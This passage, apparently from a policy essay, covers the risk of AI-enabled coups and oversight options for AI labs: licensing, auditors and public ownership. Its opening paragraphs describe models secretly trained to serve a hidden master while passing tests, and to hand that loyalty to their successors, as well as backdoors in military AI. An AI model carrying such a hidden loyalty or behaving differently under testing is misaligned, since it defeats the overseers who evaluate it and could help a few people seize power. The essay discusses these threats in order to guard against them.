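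Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a few people could end up commanding advanced AI systems. The first is singular loyalty, in which a leader openly has military or government AI built to obey that leader alone. The second is secret loyalty, in which someone at an AI developer trains a model to serve a hidden master while behaving normally in tests, which makes the loyalty harder to notice. If that model then helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, in which a small group has far more capable models than anyone else and uses them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons.

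A president, a general or the head of a lab could use AI to take power with only a handful of accomplices. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. This figure is a judgement, since there are no past cases to count.

Early access for agencies could help guard against abuse by companies, but it also carries risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* describes a scenario in which a chief executive and a few trusted researchers use their company's unreleased model to gain political power. An agency that tested such models could notice how far ahead they were, and perhaps find a hidden loyalty. But early access also gives officials a private lead over everyone else. If companies widely granted the Pentagon's request for a model that rarely refuses, they would remove a check similar to a soldier's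 refusal to obey an order. A full takeover would be riskier still, because the same people would then command the army and the best models.

Many steps would have to happen first. Armed forces still depend on people, and a month's lead over the public is probably too short to build a secret arsenal. The Pentagon also buys from several suppliers, which makes it harder for one developer to corrupt the whole force. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* warns that attackers might take over military AI through hidden backdoors or hacking, even if the generals are loyal.

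Davidson and his co-authors want models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, whoever gives the order. They also want independent checks for hidden loyalties and access to strong models to be shared more widely. The refusals are compatible on paper with the Pentagon's current policy of "any lawful use", since a coup is unlawful, but in practice the model would have to recognise an unlawful order from a commander whose lawyers called it lawful.

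### A licensing regulator, auditors or public ownership

A licensing regulator would give developers a clear legal process. In TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared AI to airlines and medicines, where companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell. A developer would submit evidence, civilian officials would check it against a published standard, and the developer could appeal a refusal. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, three years before Trump's order ruled out a licensing requirement under its testing programme.

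Such a regulator would have more legal control over the labs than the NSA has now, but its rules would be public and a court could review its decisions. It would still need the NSA to test a model's hacking ability, though civilians could make the decisions with the NSA's advice. The main danger is that the regulator would come to depend on the companies. American aviation officials let Boeing's employees carry out much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An office with a budget of $10 million a year would also have great difficulty supervising companies that raise tens of billions.

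Independent audits are easier to start, and the September accord already requires the companies to hire outside auditors. But each company chooses its auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and can dismiss it. NPR describes this relationship as lopsided, with possible conflicts of interest. Accounting had the same weakness until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. A similar board for AI could set the minimum access auditors get and publish the results without holding any model weights.

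Schneier has since gone further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes public ownership if the two companies fail financially. Something like a national laboratory would do the research under Congress's supervision. Local or regional public bodies would run the models for users, much as they run water and electricity. The models would serve the public, without advertising or a race to build AGI.

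Schneier and Sanders's proposal would give the government full legal control, but for a civilian purpose and under civilian managers. The condition they set has not been met, since investors are still funding OpenAI and Anthropic. They would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave, which is a serious problem if jhallard is right that a lab depends heavily on a few people. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs, but none of those labs produces models as capable as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

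Frazier proposes a more modest public option, in which governments would put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into independent endowments for work on health, education and the climate. The endowments would employ AI specialists who answered to neither the Pentagon nor a lab, but they would not check the security agencies.

Putting civilians in charge doesn't guarantee independence. CAISI was a civilian office with good relations with the labs, but the White House still instructed it to stop publishing, and it did. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. To be independent, a regulator or public lab would need a fixed term for its head, a budget that the president could not easily withhold, and a legal duty to publish. Even a fixed term might not protect the head, because the Supreme Court has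 been giving presidents more freedom to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.
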